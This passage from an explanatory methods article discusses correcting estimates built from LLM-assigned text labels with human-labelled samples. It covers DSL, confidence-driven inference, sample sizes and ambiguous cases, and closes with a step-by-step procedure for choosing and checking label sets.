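Labelling 100,000 texts with the model improves the estimate of the share that are negative at all by as much as about 600 extra human labels would, but it adds nothing to the 400 human labels when the researcher is estimating the share that are fully negative. The gain from a model's labels can depend heavily on how fine a distinction the researcher needs.

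In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study of tweets, DSL moved every model's estimate to within about 0.02 of the human one. But when people had labelled only a tenth of the tweets, the 95% interval was 0.30 wide with the best model and 0.46 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone. The worst model had mislabelled 48% of the tweets, so its errors probably varied more than the labels did. Combining three open-weight models narrowed the interval to about the width for human labels alone, so even together they added little precision.

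The researcher can reduce the margin of error by sampling more of the texts that the model is likely to mislabel. In the worked matrix, all the errors about which texts are fully negative occur among those that the model called negative or slightly negative. If the researcher drew 310 of the 400 texts at random from those called negative, 50 from those called slightly negative and 40 from the rest, the margin would fall from about 4 points to about 2. The correction still works because the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and can weight the text by it. Confidence-driven inference, which Baumann and colleagues tested alongside DSL, samples in this way and also gives the model's labels less weight when they aren't informative.

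The correction fails if the researcher hand-labels whichever texts are easiest, newest or most doubtful. Every text needs some chance of being selected, and the researcher has to know that chance.

Several hundred human labels are usually necessary. With 200 from each of two newspapers, the margin of error on the difference in their shares of fully negative articles would be about 8 points, so a real difference of 10 points would be barely detectable. Yang (2025), summarizing the study of 14 political science papers, recommends 600 to 1,000 labels or more. *Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, another set of reader's notes, adds that correction can increase the total error with only 200 to 400.

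Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Correction reduced false discoveries to about the expected rate but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false discoveries about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. For a study that will test one hypothesis on a modest number of texts, using only human labels may be the best choice.

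All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range if some texts have no single right label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous, and 300 of the others are negative. The negative share is then between 30% if none of the ambiguous texts count as negative and 40% if they all do. People would judge ambiguity on a random sample, and disagreement between models would help estimate it for the rest. The range becomes very wide when many texts are ambiguous, which is likely with fine labels, but it shows readers how much the result depends on borderline cases.

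### A procedure for choosing and checking labels

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by working backwards from the result.

1. **Decide what the labels are for.** Write down the average, share, ranking or comparison that the study will report, and the smallest difference that would matter. A ranking can survive badly placed thresholds, but a count can't.

2. **Choose the coarsest label set that serves this purpose.** A study of how many reviews are complaints needs only "negative or not", while a study of how angry they are needs grades. The model can still assign finer labels, which often works better, as long as the researcher decides in advance where to merge them.

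3. **Fix the model and prompt before looking at the results.** Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly beforehand and reporting every combination tried. If the prompt needs work, the researcher should improve it on separate texts. Those texts and their labels shouldn't already be online, because the model may have seen them in training. Pangakis and Wolken, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, used password-protected datasets for this reason.

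4. **Measure human and model agreement on the chosen label set.** At least two people should independently label the same random sample, with a third if the researcher wants to run the alternative annotator test. If people can't agree, the codebook needs work before anyone judges the model. The scores should use the merged labels if those are what the study will report.

5. **Look at the confusion matrix, separately for each group in the comparison.** An overall score would have hidden the difference between the two newspapers. The researcher should check whether the model overuses a label, and whether it does so more in one group than in another. If it only misplaces its thresholds, recalibration may be enough for a count, but a comparison between groups still needs checking.

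6. **Correct the estimate, or give the doubtful categories to people.** Correction suits large collections, where a few hundred human labels are cheap compared with labelling everything. In smaller ones, people can relabel the categories that cause the trouble. In the worked matrix, a person who relabelled only the 46 texts that the model called negative or slightly negative would find every fully negative text, with less than half the work of labelling all 100.

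A researcher who can afford neither option can still report a coarser result that the labels support, such as how many texts are negative rather than how many are strongly negative.
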